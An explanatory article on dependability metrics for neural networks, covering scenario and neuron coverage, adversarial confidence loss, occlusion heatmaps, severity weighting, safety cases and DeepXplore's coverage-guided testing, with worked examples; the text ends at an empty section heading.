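# Using Dependability Metrics to Guide Neural Network Development

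## Networks, activations and the development cycle

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through many small calculations whose settings are learned from examples instead of set by a programmer. Teams rarely get a usable network at the first attempt. They train one, measure it, and use the results to decide whether to gather more photographs, train again, remove parts of the network, or stop. Metric-guided iteration means choosing the next step based on a measured property of the current network or its data. Engineers disagree about which properties should guide these choices. One group of candidates is dependability metrics, which are numbers meant to show how far people can justifiably rely on a network.

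### Neurons, layers and activations

A neural network does its calculations in neurons, which are arranged in layers. An input layer holds the raw numbers (pixel values, say), an output layer gives the network's output, and hidden layers lie between them. According to the *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026), the teaching text of an international body that certifies software testers, each neuron after the input layer multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a number of its own, called the bias. It then applies an activation function to the sum, and the result is the neuron's activation.

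The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is a very common activation function. It leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(u) = max(0, u). A neuron is "on" for a given input when its activation exceeds a threshold, often zero, and "off" otherwise.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives an example network small enough to work through by hand. Two inputs, each between 0 and 1, feed a first hidden layer of three neurons, and every bias is zero.

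| Neuron | Weights on the two inputs | Input (0, 1) | Input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 and 1 | sum 1, activation 1, on | sum 4, activation 4, on |
| Second | 0 and −2 | sum −2, activation 0, off | sum 0, activation 0, off |
| Third | −1 and 1 | sum 1, activation 1, on | sum −1, activation 0, off |

A layer's activation pattern is the list of which of its neurons are on and off for one input. Here it is on-off-on for the input (0, 1) and on-off-off for (1, 0). The three activations are the inputs to the next layer, which repeats the computation with its own weights.

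The second neuron's sum, −2 times the second input, can never be positive, so no permitted input switches the neuron on. A developer could delete it without changing any output. This is the simplest case of pruning, which means removing parts of a network that contribute little so that it runs faster and takes less memory. Few neurons in a large network are likely to be completely inactive, so pruning usually does some damage, and developers then retrain the network to adjust the remaining weights. *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure of this kind from one of two industrial projects. The developers repeatedly removed 2% of the network's channels (groups of neurons that apply the same weights across an image), choosing those whose activations were most often zero, and ran ten rounds of training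 between cuts.

### Training and held-out accuracy

Weights start as small random numbers. In training, software feeds labelled examples through the network, compares each output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the error, or loss. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs.

A network can do well on the examples it trained on and badly on new ones, so developers split their labelled data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, and the validation set to compare versions and tune settings such as the number of layers. They hold back the test set until the end, because if they choose the best of thirty versions by validation score, that score is probably slightly inflated by luck. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues advise that if the test score is much lower than the validation score, the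 team may have to go back to training or even to preparing the data.

Held-out accuracy is the share of right answers on labelled data kept out of training. It is the field's default measure, but it can mislead. The eye-disease data that Sahu and colleagues describe held 9,316 positive cases and 25,810 negative ones. A network that labelled every case negative would be right about 73% of the time but find no sick patients. Testers therefore often also report recall, the share of actual positives that the network identifies.

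Held-out data usually comes from the same source as the training data and has the same gaps. *Requirements for Developing Robust Neural Networks* (Hyatt and Lee, 2019) describes this problem in commercial face recognition. Developers trained and validated their systems on images with too few women and people with dark skin. The scores therefore looked fine during development, even though performance on dark-skinned women was, on some measures, up to ten times worse than on light-skinned men.

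### One turn of the cycle

Hyatt and Lee also describe the usual procedure for building a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes. The team collects labelled data and splits it, then chooses an architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the layers) and a training scheme. It trains the network until validation accuracy stops rising. If the result is disappointing, the team changes the architecture or training scheme and repeats the cycle. Finally, it runs the best version on the test set.

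Their complaint is that a single number drives every major decision in this loop. They call validation accuracy necessary but not sufficient, and they would have teams set robustness standards in advance and change the architecture and retrain, possibly with more data, whenever a network misses them. Once a team admits other measurements, it also has more to choose from at the "decide" stage. A measurement can recommend:

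- collecting or labelling data, for instance when the dataset has no images of muddy roads under cloud;
- augmenting the data, which means adding altered copies of existing examples, such as photographs with artificial noise or snow;
- changing the architecture or the loss. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, suggest a heavier penalty in training when a network for cars mistakes a pedestrian for empty background;
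- pruning, when many neurons stay off;
- adding a runtime monitor, a check during operation that warns when an input's activation pattern did not occur in training;
- releasing the network, or stopping work on it.

Some of these steps take much more work than others. Adding new data sends the team back to the beginning, whereas adding a monitor leaves the network unchanged. Any step that involves retraining changes the weights, so the activation figures that prompted it no longer describe the network and the team has to measure again.

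*nn-dependability-kit* (2018), which presents a software tool for computing dependability metrics, links them to phases of a product's life, starting with data preparation, training and validation. Sahu and colleagues follow the same scheme through to operation, when the runtime monitor is used.

### Dependability in computer engineering

*Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, traces concern about dependable computing back to 1834, when Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended having "separate and independent computers" do the same computation, preferably by different methods. The electronic machines of the 1940s and 1950s had unreliable parts, so their builders ran two or three copies of a component and compared the results. A joint committee of computer engineers began work on a shared vocabulary in 1980, and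 Jean-Claude Laprie published a synthesis in 1985.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the mature definition of dependability as the ability to deliver service that "can justifiably be trusted". The word "justifiably" is important because the paper defines trust as accepted dependence, and people can place a lot of trust in a system that deserves little. The paper adds a second definition for deciding whether a particular system is dependable, which requires that failures be no more frequent or serious than its users can accept. Dependability, in this account, includes availability, reliability, safety, integrity (no improper alterations to the system) and maintainability.

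Some of this is hard to apply to neural networks. In the 2004 taxonomy, a service can fail because the system departs from its specification or because the specification described the job poorly. A network that reads retinal photographs has little specification beyond its labelled examples, so the second kind of failure is hard to rule out. The taxonomy also left open how to measure dependability, stating that no consensus had yet emerged.

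Cheng and colleagues, most of them at the Bavarian research institute fortiss, proposed eight metrics for networks in cars and organised them under four attributes of their own. Robustness is the network's ability to withstand distortion and deliberate disturbance. Interpretability is how well people understand what the network has learned. Completeness means that the training data covers the important scenarios, and correctness means that the network does its task without errors. Robustness was already a secondary attribute in the older scheme. Completeness departs further from that scheme because it describes training data, which conventional programs don't have.

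### Why code coverage does not carry over

Software testers have long asked how much of a program their tests exercise. One measure is code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during testing. Coverage matters because tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a program whose bug appears for exactly one input value, which random tests would almost never hit.

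The measure gives almost no information about a neural network, because the code mostly multiplies, adds and applies the activation function, over and over. In the example above, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) run the same lines but activate different neurons. The network treats them differently because of its weights, which no programmer wrote. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs ran every line of code for each network they tried, while most of the neurons stayed off.

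An obvious fix is to treat neurons like a program's branches, the points where it can go one way or another. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) makes this comparison and argues that coverage of a network should be based on neuron activity. But each additional neuron doubles the number of possible on-off patterns, so three neurons have eight patterns and a layer of 256 has 2<sup>256</sup>, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, which is far too many to test. Cheng and colleagues give this as a reason not to apply the stricter coverage rules of aviation software to networks, and they settle for checking small groups of neurons at a time.

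Unreachable patterns also make coverage hard to interpret. Of the eight on-off patterns in the small example, permitted inputs can produce only three: all off, on-off-off and on-off-on. A tester can check this by hand for three neurons, but in a layer of 256 will often be unable to tell whether coverage is low because the tests are poor or because the missing patterns are impossible.

### Data, test set or network

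A metric can describe the data, the test set or the network, and much of the later argument depends on keeping these apart.

Scenario coverage is the share of pairs of operating conditions, such as rain with a curved road, that occur in a dataset. It describes the data, so a team can compute it before any network exists. Perturbation loss measures how much a network's confidence in the right answer falls, on average, when someone disturbs its inputs. It requires test images, as held-out accuracy does, but the team uses them to measure the network and hopes that another fair sample would give a similar result.

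Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one input in a set switches on, and it originally described the test set. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) uses accuracy to measure how well the model performs and coverage to measure how adequate the testing is. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also defines coverage metrics and model quality metrics as separate groups. In the small example, a test set containing only (0, 1) covers two of the three neurons, and one containing only (1, 0) covers one. The network is the same in both cases, so the lower coverage doesn't indicate a defect in it. High coverage doesn't show that the network is sound either, since Dussa-Zieger and colleagues warn that a network can have the right activations for the wrong reasons.

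The same formula can also be used to measure changes in the network. If a team keeps the inputs fixed and continues training, any change in coverage must come from the network. Sahu and colleagues use coverage in both ways. They introduce neuron k-projection coverage as a measure of how complete a test set is. It is the share of possible on-off combinations, across every group of k neurons in a layer, that a set of inputs produces. Later they treat a fall in this coverage during training as a hint that the network could work with fewer neurons. Both uses are legitimate, but a tester wants high coverage, while a developer hoping to prune the network welcomes low coverage. A coverage figure is therefore hard to use without knowing what the team held fixed.

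### Three views and four tests

Cheng and colleagues, and later Sahu and colleagues, hold that a team should follow a set of dependability metrics, each tied to a phase of development and to a remedy. Pei and colleagues treat neuron coverage as central, because inputs that activate more of a network should expose more varied errors, which can then be used in training. The third view is that a team should ignore individual neurons and base its choices only on measured outcomes, meaning held-out accuracy and, where it matters, performance on disturbed or unfamiliar inputs. This view is closest to the ordinary practice that Hyatt and Lee criticise, though it can use more than one measure.

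Sahu and colleagues reported gains in accuracy, efficiency, robustness and trust, which are four reasonable tests of any such guide. A rise in accuracy from one version to the next is weak evidence, because another round of training might have produced it anyway. It is more useful to compare the gain with what the same effort would achieve if applied another way. Efficiency is easier to establish, by timing predictions and measuring memory at roughly equal accuracy. Robustness tests need disturbances that were not in the augmented training data, since a network trained on noisy pictures ought to improve on noisy pictures. Trust is the hardest to test. Developers may well feel surer of a network after studying its activations, but by Avižienis and colleagues' definition, the measurements must justify depending on it.

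## Eight dependability metrics and the step each one recommends

Standards such as ISO 26262 require carmakers to show that every safety-relevant component meets its safety goals. For a neural network that detects pedestrians, a high accuracy score is weak evidence because it doesn't show which pedestrians the network misses or why. Cheng and colleagues proposed eight metrics to address this problem in their 2018 paper. Each metric is meant to supply a different kind of evidence, and nearly all come with a suggestion for what to do when the result is poor.

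### The case for several measures

Hyatt and Lee make the fuller argument against relying on validation accuracy. Gaps in the training data are only one of the flaws that a good score can hide. A face classifier can only answer with one of the faces it was trained on, so it may confidently name a person when shown a picture of something else. An attacker can often cause a wrong answer by changing an image too slightly for anyone to notice. An ordinary validation set contains few or no such images, so accuracy on it doesn't reveal these failures. Developers may also be unable to work out why the classifier decides as it does, which makes faults hard to find and harder to trace. Hyatt and Lee don't think a human checker solves the problem either, because people tend to trust answers that look authoritative, and constant checking cancels the benefit of automation.

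"Using Dependability Metrics to Guide Neural Network Development" also expects the measures to overlap, because networks whose decisions people can follow tend to resist attacks better. Early on, a team could therefore optimise the measure that is easiest to compute and keep the others as independent tests. The paper warns that all this will need larger networks and much more money. It declines to endorse any robustness metric and says that without a complete theory of machine learning, every choice will be "somewhat ad hoc".

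Cheng and colleagues want metrics that suit neural networks and are quick to compute, with at least two for each of their four attributes. They reject the share of activated neurons as a metric because a single neuron usually has little effect on the whole network's output.

| Metric | What the team needs | Attributes | Remedy for a poor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario coverage | Data labelled by operating condition | Completeness, correctness | Collect images of missing combinations |
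| Neuron k-projection coverage | A chosen layer and a group size, k | Completeness, correctness | Find inputs that produce the missing on-off combinations |
| Activation-pattern spread | Images from one scenario, a chosen layer, a number of groups | Robustness, interpretability, completeness | Investigate why similar images activate the layer differently |
| Adversarial confidence loss | Test images, a list of disturbances, a limit on their strength | Robustness, correctness | Train on disturbed images, or use training methods with provable bounds |
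| Scenario-based performance | Test results sorted by scenario | Completeness, correctness | None given |
| Interpretation precision | Images with each object outlined pixel by pixel | Interpretability, correctness | Add images of the object in other surroundings |
| Occlusion sensitivity | The same outlined images | Robustness, interpretability | Add images in which the object is partly hidden |
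| Severity-weighted confusion | A weight for each kind of mistake | Correctness | Add examples, or penalise the worst mistakes more in training |

Six of the eight metrics are labeled with "correctness", which is too many if correctness means performing the task without errors. Only scenario-based performance and severity-weighted confusion count errors directly. Scenario coverage, for example, would be the same whether the network performed well or badly.

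### Scenario coverage

A scenario is one choice from each list of operating conditions. The 2018 example has three kinds of weather (sunny, cloudy, rainy), three road surfaces (stone, mud, tarmac) and two road shapes (straight, curvy), which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 scenarios. A team could photograph all eighteen, but the number multiplies with every condition it adds. The metric therefore counts pairs:

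scenario coverage = pairs of conditions found in the data ÷ pairs that could occur

Weather and surface form nine pairs, weather and shape form six, and surface and shape form another six, so there are 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 in all. A picture of a sunny, straight stone road covers sunny with stone, sunny with straight, and stone with straight. A picture of a rainy, curvy tarmac road covers three different pairs. Together the two images score 6/21, or 29%. (The paper misprints the denominator here as 2 + 6 + 6, but has 9 + 6 + 6 further down.)

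A third image of another sunny, straight stone road would add no new pairs. A sunny, curvy stone road would add two, because the data already has sunny with stone. A cloudy, curvy mud road would add three, the most any image can, and raise the score to 9/21, or 43%. Nine carefully chosen images can cover all 21 pairs.

The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Twenty conditions of three values each produce about 3.5 billion scenarios but only 1,710 pairs. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) worked out the mathematics behind the metric in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*. They generalise from pairs to groups of any fixed size k, and let experts write rules that exclude impossible cases, such as a car in the second lane of a one-lane road. Experts can also weight important conditions, so that a pair counts as fully covered only when it has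 enough images. If two conditions each have a weight of three and the team multiplies the weights, their pair needs nine images.

A small demonstration started with five images described by six conditions, such as weather, number of lanes and oncoming traffic. A program repeatedly searched for the scenario that would add the most new pairs and used a driving simulator to draw it. Six generated images completed the coverage.

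*nn-dependability-kit* applies the same method to real photographs. Six pictures of a motorway near Munich, described by weather, time of day, lane, curvature and surface, cover 32 of 57 possible pairs. The tool suggests that the next picture should show the inner lane of a dry, right-bending road on a cloudy night, which would cover seven more pairs. This suggestion is specific enough for a driver to act on, whereas simply driving more kilometres would mostly produce repeats.

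### The evidence for counting pairs

Pairwise coverage comes from ordinary software testing. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that software failures in a variety of fields came from combinations of relatively few conditions. For example, a program might fail only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2, and testing every pair of values would have a good chance of exposing that failure. If no failure needs more than n conditions at once, testing every combination of n is in effect exhaustive. But pairs are not enough even for conventional programs. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from NIST, the American standards institute where much of this research took place, says that many failures need more than two conditions and recommends covering combinations of four to six.

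A fault in conventional software usually appears whenever its conditions occur, so one test is enough to find it. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a neural network, by contrast, learns from repetition, so a combination that occurs once in the training data may hardly affect it. In a pilot study with several classical learning algorithms (not neural networks specifically), they measured how often each combination occurred and varied the imbalance. Performance sometimes rose with imbalance and sometimes fell, and adding data did not always remove the effect. A filled cell in the table of pairs is therefore much weaker evidence about training data than about a set of software tests.

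Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, provide some of the best support for the metric. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it belonged to a group of digits with closed loops, how dark the image was, and its position in a simplified map of the images learned by a second network. They then divided the test images into covered images, whose pairs of factor values all occurred in the training data, and uncovered images, which had at least one new pair. At a rotation of 30 degrees, the network correctly classified 76% of the covered images and 51% of the uncovered ones. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%. Every image in each comparison had the same rotation, so the difference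 isn't simply due to some digits being rotated more than others.

The result depends heavily on the choice of factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the position on the learned map, the link between coverage and error disappeared, because rotating a digit hardly changes the remaining factors. A team that lists weather and road shape but forgets low sun in the camera could fill its table and learn little about where the network fails.

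Difficult images were also easier to find than to use for training. Further training on uncovered images alone did not improve performance on strongly rotated digits, and mixing them into a random sample lowered accuracy. Sampling from the wider regions of the map that contained uncovered images worked better. Cody and colleagues suspect that the uncovered images were edge cases, which would explain why they were hard to classify but made poor training data. This casts some doubt on the 2018 paper's remedy of collecting whatever is missing.

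According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), the European aviation regulator now expects data to be both complete and representative. In representative data, conditions occur about as often as the intended use implies. Pair coverage can't show this, because one image of a muddy road fills the same cell as a thousand would. The two aims can also conflict, because adding many rare combinations makes the data less like normal operation. The regulator's guidance doesn't set a metric or a pass mark for either property. Stefani and colleagues propose their own thresholds for representativeness, which they describe as engineering advice with no regulatory force.

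### Combinations and spread within a layer

Neuron k-projection coverage applies the same counting to the neurons of a chosen layer, with on and off as the two values of each condition. For a layer of c neurons:

neuron k-projection coverage = on-off combinations produced ÷ (C(c, k) × 2<sup>k</sup>)

Here C(c, k) is the number of different groups of k neurons. The three-neuron layer from the first section has three pairs of neurons, so it has 3 × 4 = 12 cells when k = 2. The input (0, 1) gave the pattern on-off-on and (1, 0) gave on-off-off, which together fill five cells. A layer of 256 neurons has 130,560 cells when k = 2, a manageable number compared with 2<sup>256</sup> full patterns. Setting k = 1 gives a version of ordinary neuron coverage that also checks whether each neuron has been off.

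Cheng and colleagues justify the metric by assuming that an active neuron near the output has detected some high-level feature, so that combinations of active neurons represent scenarios nobody had to list in advance. That would be an advantage over hand-written conditions, which can omit a condition such as low sun. But the remedy is much harder to follow, because a team asked to cover "neuron 14 on with neuron 200 off" doesn't know what to photograph, as it would with "cloudy with mud". The combination may also be impossible. In the small layer, the second neuron never switches on and the third switches on only when the first is on, so no set of permitted inputs can fill more than seven of the twelve cells.

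Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, three of the paper's authors, argued in their work on projection coverage from the same year that coverage of a network's internals was less likely to bring direct benefits as long as developers can't control what an individual neuron means and can only study it afterwards. All three then included this kind of coverage in the paper's metrics. The positions are compatible if the metric is a supplement, but they hardly suggest strong confidence in it.

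Activation-pattern spread measures whether similar images produce similar amounts of activity. The team takes images from a single scenario, counts how many neurons each one switches on in a chosen layer, and sorts the images into groups by that count. Then:

spread = images outside the largest group and its two neighbours ÷ all images

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and the team sorts images into ten groups by the number of neurons they activate. Of 200 images of straight tarmac roads in rain, 120 activate between 40 and 50 neurons, 60 fall into the groups on either side, and 20 fall elsewhere. The spread is 20/200, or 10%. Those 20 images are worth checking because they may be mislabeled or contain something missing from the list of conditions.

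The score depends on the number of groups. With only three groups, and the middle one largest, the spread is always zero. The metric also ignores which neurons are on, so two images that activate entirely different halves of a layer look identical. In a related check, Sahu and colleagues plot the counts for all images of one class and treat a narrow graph as the sign of a good network.

### Disturbed images and separate scenarios

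Adversarial confidence loss asks how far the network's confidence in the right answer falls under the worst of several disturbances. The list can include rotation, distortion and deliberate attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. For each test image the team applies every disturbance, keeps the largest fall, and averages these over the test set:

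adversarial confidence loss = average over images of the lowest value of (confidence after − confidence before)

The paper's example applies three disturbances to a picture of a car. The fast gradient sign method lowers the network's confidence the most, from 0.91 to 0.69, so this image contributes −0.22 to the score. Scores nearer zero are better.

*nn-dependability-kit* has a version called perturbation loss, which is more useful for deciding what to do next because it reports the average and largest fall in confidence for each disturbance separately. On a network for German traffic signs, random noise reduced confidence in one picture of an "end of no overtaking" sign from 100% to 16.6%. Over the whole dataset, haze and fog had almost no effect, while snow and the fast gradient sign method did considerable harm. A team with these results can see that it needs snowy pictures but not foggy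 ones.

Two networks' worst-case scores are comparable only if both were tested with the same list of disturbances at the same strength, because adding a disturbance can only worsen the score or leave it unchanged. Even then, the score can favor a network with low initial confidence. A network that starts at 0.3 can fall by at most 0.3, so it may look sturdier than one that falls from 0.95 to 0.6 and still gets the answer right.

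For scenario-based performance, Cheng and colleagues give no details or formula. They suggest either reporting a familiar measure, such as validation accuracy or mean time between failures, for each scenario, or discounting the overall figure for scenarios missing from the data. The breakdown by scenario is useful because a team that sees 99% accuracy in sunshine and 70% in rain knows where to work. The discount is harder to defend. If it means multiplying accuracy by scenario coverage, a network with 95% accuracy and 9/21 coverage would score 41%, which doesn't estimate how often the network will be right anywhere.

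### Two scores from one heatmap

Interpretation precision and occlusion sensitivity start from the same experiment. Software covers part of the image with a small patch, records the network's confidence in its original answer, then moves the patch and repeats. The results form a heatmap with one value per patch position. A position is "hot" if covering it pushes confidence below a threshold the team chooses. The team also needs the true outline of the object to know which positions cover part of it.

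In the paper's drawing of a pedestrian, thirty positions cover part of the body. Nine positions are hot, and five of those are on the body, at the head. The other four are in the surroundings. This gives:

interpretation precision = hot positions on the object ÷ all hot positions = 5/9, or 56%

occlusion sensitivity = hot positions on the object ÷ all positions on the object = 5/30, or 17%

High interpretation precision is good because it means the network relies on the pedestrian and not on the pavement. Low occlusion sensitivity is also good, since covering a small part of the pedestrian then seldom disrupts the prediction. The average can still hide a weakness, however. If the few sensitive positions are always at the head, the team should check whether the network finds people whose heads are behind a signpost. In a real photograph from the same paper, the network recognised a red car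 mostly from the car itself, but many of the hot positions for a person standing in front of the car were in the wrong place.

Improving occlusion sensitivity can make interpretation precision worse. Suppose a team adds pictures of partly hidden pedestrians, the recommended remedy for occlusion sensitivity, and the hot positions on the body fall from five to two while the four in the surroundings remain. Occlusion sensitivity improves from 5/30 to 2/30, but interpretation precision drops from 5/9 to 2/6, although the network depends on the surroundings no more than before. If there are no hot positions at all, interpretation precision is 0/0, which is undefined. A developer who looked at the two scores without the heatmap could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

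### Mistakes of different severity

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike. For traffic, Cheng and colleagues rank them by danger using plus signs:

| True object | Taken for a pedestrian | Taken for a vehicle | Taken for background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | correct | ++ | ++++ |
| Vehicle | + | correct | +++ |
| Background | + | + | correct |

Missing a pedestrian is the worst error, since pedestrians have no protection. If a team counts each plus sign as one penalty point, a network that overlooks ten pedestrians scores 40 points and one that reports ten imaginary pedestrians scores 10, even though their accuracy may be the same. The paper leaves the numbers to the user, who has to decide whether an overlooked pedestrian is four times or four thousand times as bad as a false alarm. The ranking of two networks can depend on that choice.

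Even a good set of weights doesn't account for where a mistake happens. In *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021) consider networks that label every pixel of an image. Five scattered wrong pixels probably don't matter, since one pixel from their example camera covers less than a centimetre at 50 metres. Five in a cluster matter more, and a cluster in the car's path matters most. Their metric ignores small errors along the edges of objects and raises an alarm when wrong pixels are dense enough in an area that affects safety. This is closer to what an engineer wants to know, but it requires more assumptions about the camera and how much room the car leaves around obstacles.

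### A safety argument from data to operation

*nn-dependability-kit* fits several of these metrics into a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing a safety argument as a tree. The goal at the top is the claim that engineers want to establish. Strategies divide it into smaller goals, assumptions state what the argument takes for granted, and the "solutions" at the bottom are the evidence. In this diagram, the top goal is that the network functions correctly, assuming the hardware and conventional software do not fail. The strategy is to argue for correctness in each phase of the product's life.

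| Phase | What the team must show | Evidence from the kit |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | The labels are right and the data covers the operating scenarios | Scenario coverage and suggestions for new cases |
| Training and validation | The network is accurate across scenarios, for reasons people can understand | Interpretation precision, occlusion sensitivity |
| Testing and generalisation | The network withstands known disturbances and obeys stated rules | Ordinary performance measures, perturbation loss, formal verification |
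| Operation | Each decision resembles cases from training | Runtime monitor |

Formal verification proves that a network follows a rule for every input within given limits, whereas testing checks only some of those inputs. The kit's example is a network that chooses which car an automatic cruise control should follow. The network has slots for up to ten detected vehicles, and if only eight are present, it must never choose slot nine or ten.

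Such proofs are hard for large networks, so the *nn-dependability-kit* project page advises users to analyse only the last few layers. If a property cannot be proved for every possible input to those layers, users can restrict the proof to the range of activations that the training data produced. The proof then holds only while activations stay within that range, which a monitor can check during operation.

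Sahu and colleagues add activation-pattern spread to the validation phase and neuron k-projection coverage to the testing phase. A developer is meant to start from a goal in the diagram and follow the branches to a suitable tool. In their two industrial projects, however, the teams chose metrics through discussion and did not use the diagram. Both teams left out scenario coverage, one because its images had few labels and the other because conditions in a road tunnel hardly vary.

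### From a better score to fewer failures

The diagram shows where each piece of evidence belongs, but not whether the evidence is enough, and its designers concede that the diagram may be incomplete. Cheng and colleagues report no experiment in which improving one of the eight scores made a network fail less often. They describe a "complete and validated set" of metrics as their ultimate goal, so they evidently did not think they had one yet. Scenario coverage is the simplest example of a metric on which a high score isn't enough. Nine images can cover every pair in the weather and road example, but they are far too few to train a network to drive a car safely.

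Chih-Hong Cheng, the lead author, later made a similar objection. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021), he, Schuster and Burton write that standard quality measures for networks have "very obscure connections to safety", and that neuron coverage and many similar criteria lack a concrete connection to dependability. Their main example is a common score for networks that draw boxes around objects. It divides the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover. A box that covers 80% of a pedestrian and nothing else scores 0.8, but leaves part of the person in what the car treats as free road. A box that encloses the whole person but has three times the area of the true box scores only 0.33, even though a car that stays outside it can't hit the person.

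They therefore define a safe detection as one whose box fully contains the true box, so a team that improves this score knows which danger it is reducing. To improve it without retraining, the team measures how much it would have to enlarge the boxes to enclose every detected pedestrian in the training data, for instance 1.9 times in width and 1.2 times in height, and enlarges all future boxes by that amount. The team also needs a second metric to discourage oversized boxes, because a box filling the entire image would always count as safe but the car would never move.

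Cheng, Schuster and Burton then drew the safety argument for this remedy in the same notation as the kit's diagram and translated it into formal logic. Its two premises were that the training data faithfully represents the conditions of use and that the enlarged boxes cover every label in the training data. A theorem prover could not derive from these that the boxes will cover every pedestrian on the road. The argument also needed the premise that the human-drawn labels enclose the pedestrians, and a rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. The rule is trivial, but the premise about labels is a factual claim that could be false. They had also made the rest of the proof easy by interpreting "faithfully represents" as the extremely strong claim that whatever holds for the training data holds in use. An argument based on scenario coverage would have to derive something like that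 claim from "every pair occurs", and the 2018 papers don't include that step.

Later safety work explicitly requires developers to make this link. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, follows a method in which developers must justify how the hazards of the whole system relate to the performance they require of the network.

Developers can also start from the hazard and work down to the metric. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The safety analysis sets an acceptable probability of losing the warning and divides it among the components. After allowing for two signs per flight, the analysis limits the sign detector's probability of missing a sign to 2 in 10,000. The camera supplies twelve images in the time available,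 and the system confirms a sign once the network has found it in enough of them.

The acceptable miss rate depends heavily on that last rule. In a simplified calculation that treats misses as independent, the network could miss the sign in 49% of images and still meet the target if one detection out of twelve were enough, but in only about 12% if six were required. The true requirement would be stricter, because consecutive images look alike and misses are likely to come in runs. None of the eight metrics comes with a target that a team could derive this way, so the team has to decide for itself when a score is good enough to stop.

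## Neuron coverage as a guide to testing and retraining

Software testers look for inputs that make a program fail, fix the program, and look again. They use coverage to direct the search towards code that earlier tests missed. In 2017, Pei and colleagues proposed doing the same for neural networks, using neuron coverage to direct the search and retraining as the fix.

### The argument for searching by coverage

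Held-out test sets contain few unusual inputs. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red things. If the network mistakes a red nose for part of a car, testers won't notice until they try a picture of a clown. A search for inputs that cause unusual activity inside the network might find the mistake even if no tester thought to include such a picture.

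In *DeepHunter*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) point out that coverage-guided testing has uncovered thousands of bugs in ordinary software, many of them decades old. Some evidence also suggests that different inputs activate different neurons. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of handwritten digits in a network of 268 neurons, where each image activated about 84. Pairs of images shared an average of 74 active neurons when they showed the same digit and 46 when they showed different digits.

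The clown example also shows a weakness of neuron coverage. The measure counts each neuron separately, so a photograph of an ordinary face and one of a red car would together cover both neurons. Adding a photograph of the clown would then not increase coverage.

### How DeepXplore finds a failure

Pei and colleagues' program, DeepXplore, needs at least two networks trained for the same task. It treats disagreement between them as a sign that one is wrong, which avoids the need for a person to label every test. The search works as follows:

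1. Take an image that every network labels the same way, for instance as a car.
2. Choose one network at random. The aim is to change its answer while the others keep theirs.
3. Choose a neuron that no earlier test has switched on.
4. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score below, and alter the image in the direction that raises it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the chosen network disagrees with the others. Save the image, record which neurons it switched on, and start again with another image.

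The score combines the two goals:

score = other networks' total confidence in the original label − λ<sub>1</sub> × chosen network's confidence in it + λ<sub>2</sub> × output of the inactive neuron

The user sets λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> to weight the parts of the score. Suppose λ<sub>1</sub> is 1, λ<sub>2</sub> is 0.1, the neuron's output is 0, and three networks are each 90% confident that a picture shows a car. The score starts at 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. If darkening the picture lowers the chosen network's confidence to 0.4 and the others' to 0.85, and raises the neuron's output to 0.5, the score becomes 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.4 + 0.05 = 1.35. If the only possible labels are "car" and "face", the chosen network now labels the picture "face", so the program has found a disagreement.

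Users can limit the changes to realistic ones. For photographs, DeepXplore could lighten or darken the whole image, cover part of it with a rectangle, or add small black spots like dirt on a lens. For Android apps, it could only add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components, so that the app would still work. The program found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each of fifteen networks from 2,000 starting inputs. One driving network correctly turned left, but turned right into a guard rail when the picture was slightly darker.

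Retraining needs labels, which DeepXplore gets by taking a majority vote of the networks. This saves a lot of work, but the majority can be wrong, and DeepXplore cannot find a mistake that every network makes. Pei and colleagues think shared mistakes are unlikely because teams usually build their networks independently. That is less convincing if the teams trained on the same data, since their networks may have the same gaps. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) also argues that the need for several networks prevents the method from scaling to state-of-the-art ones.

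### Evidence from the first experiments

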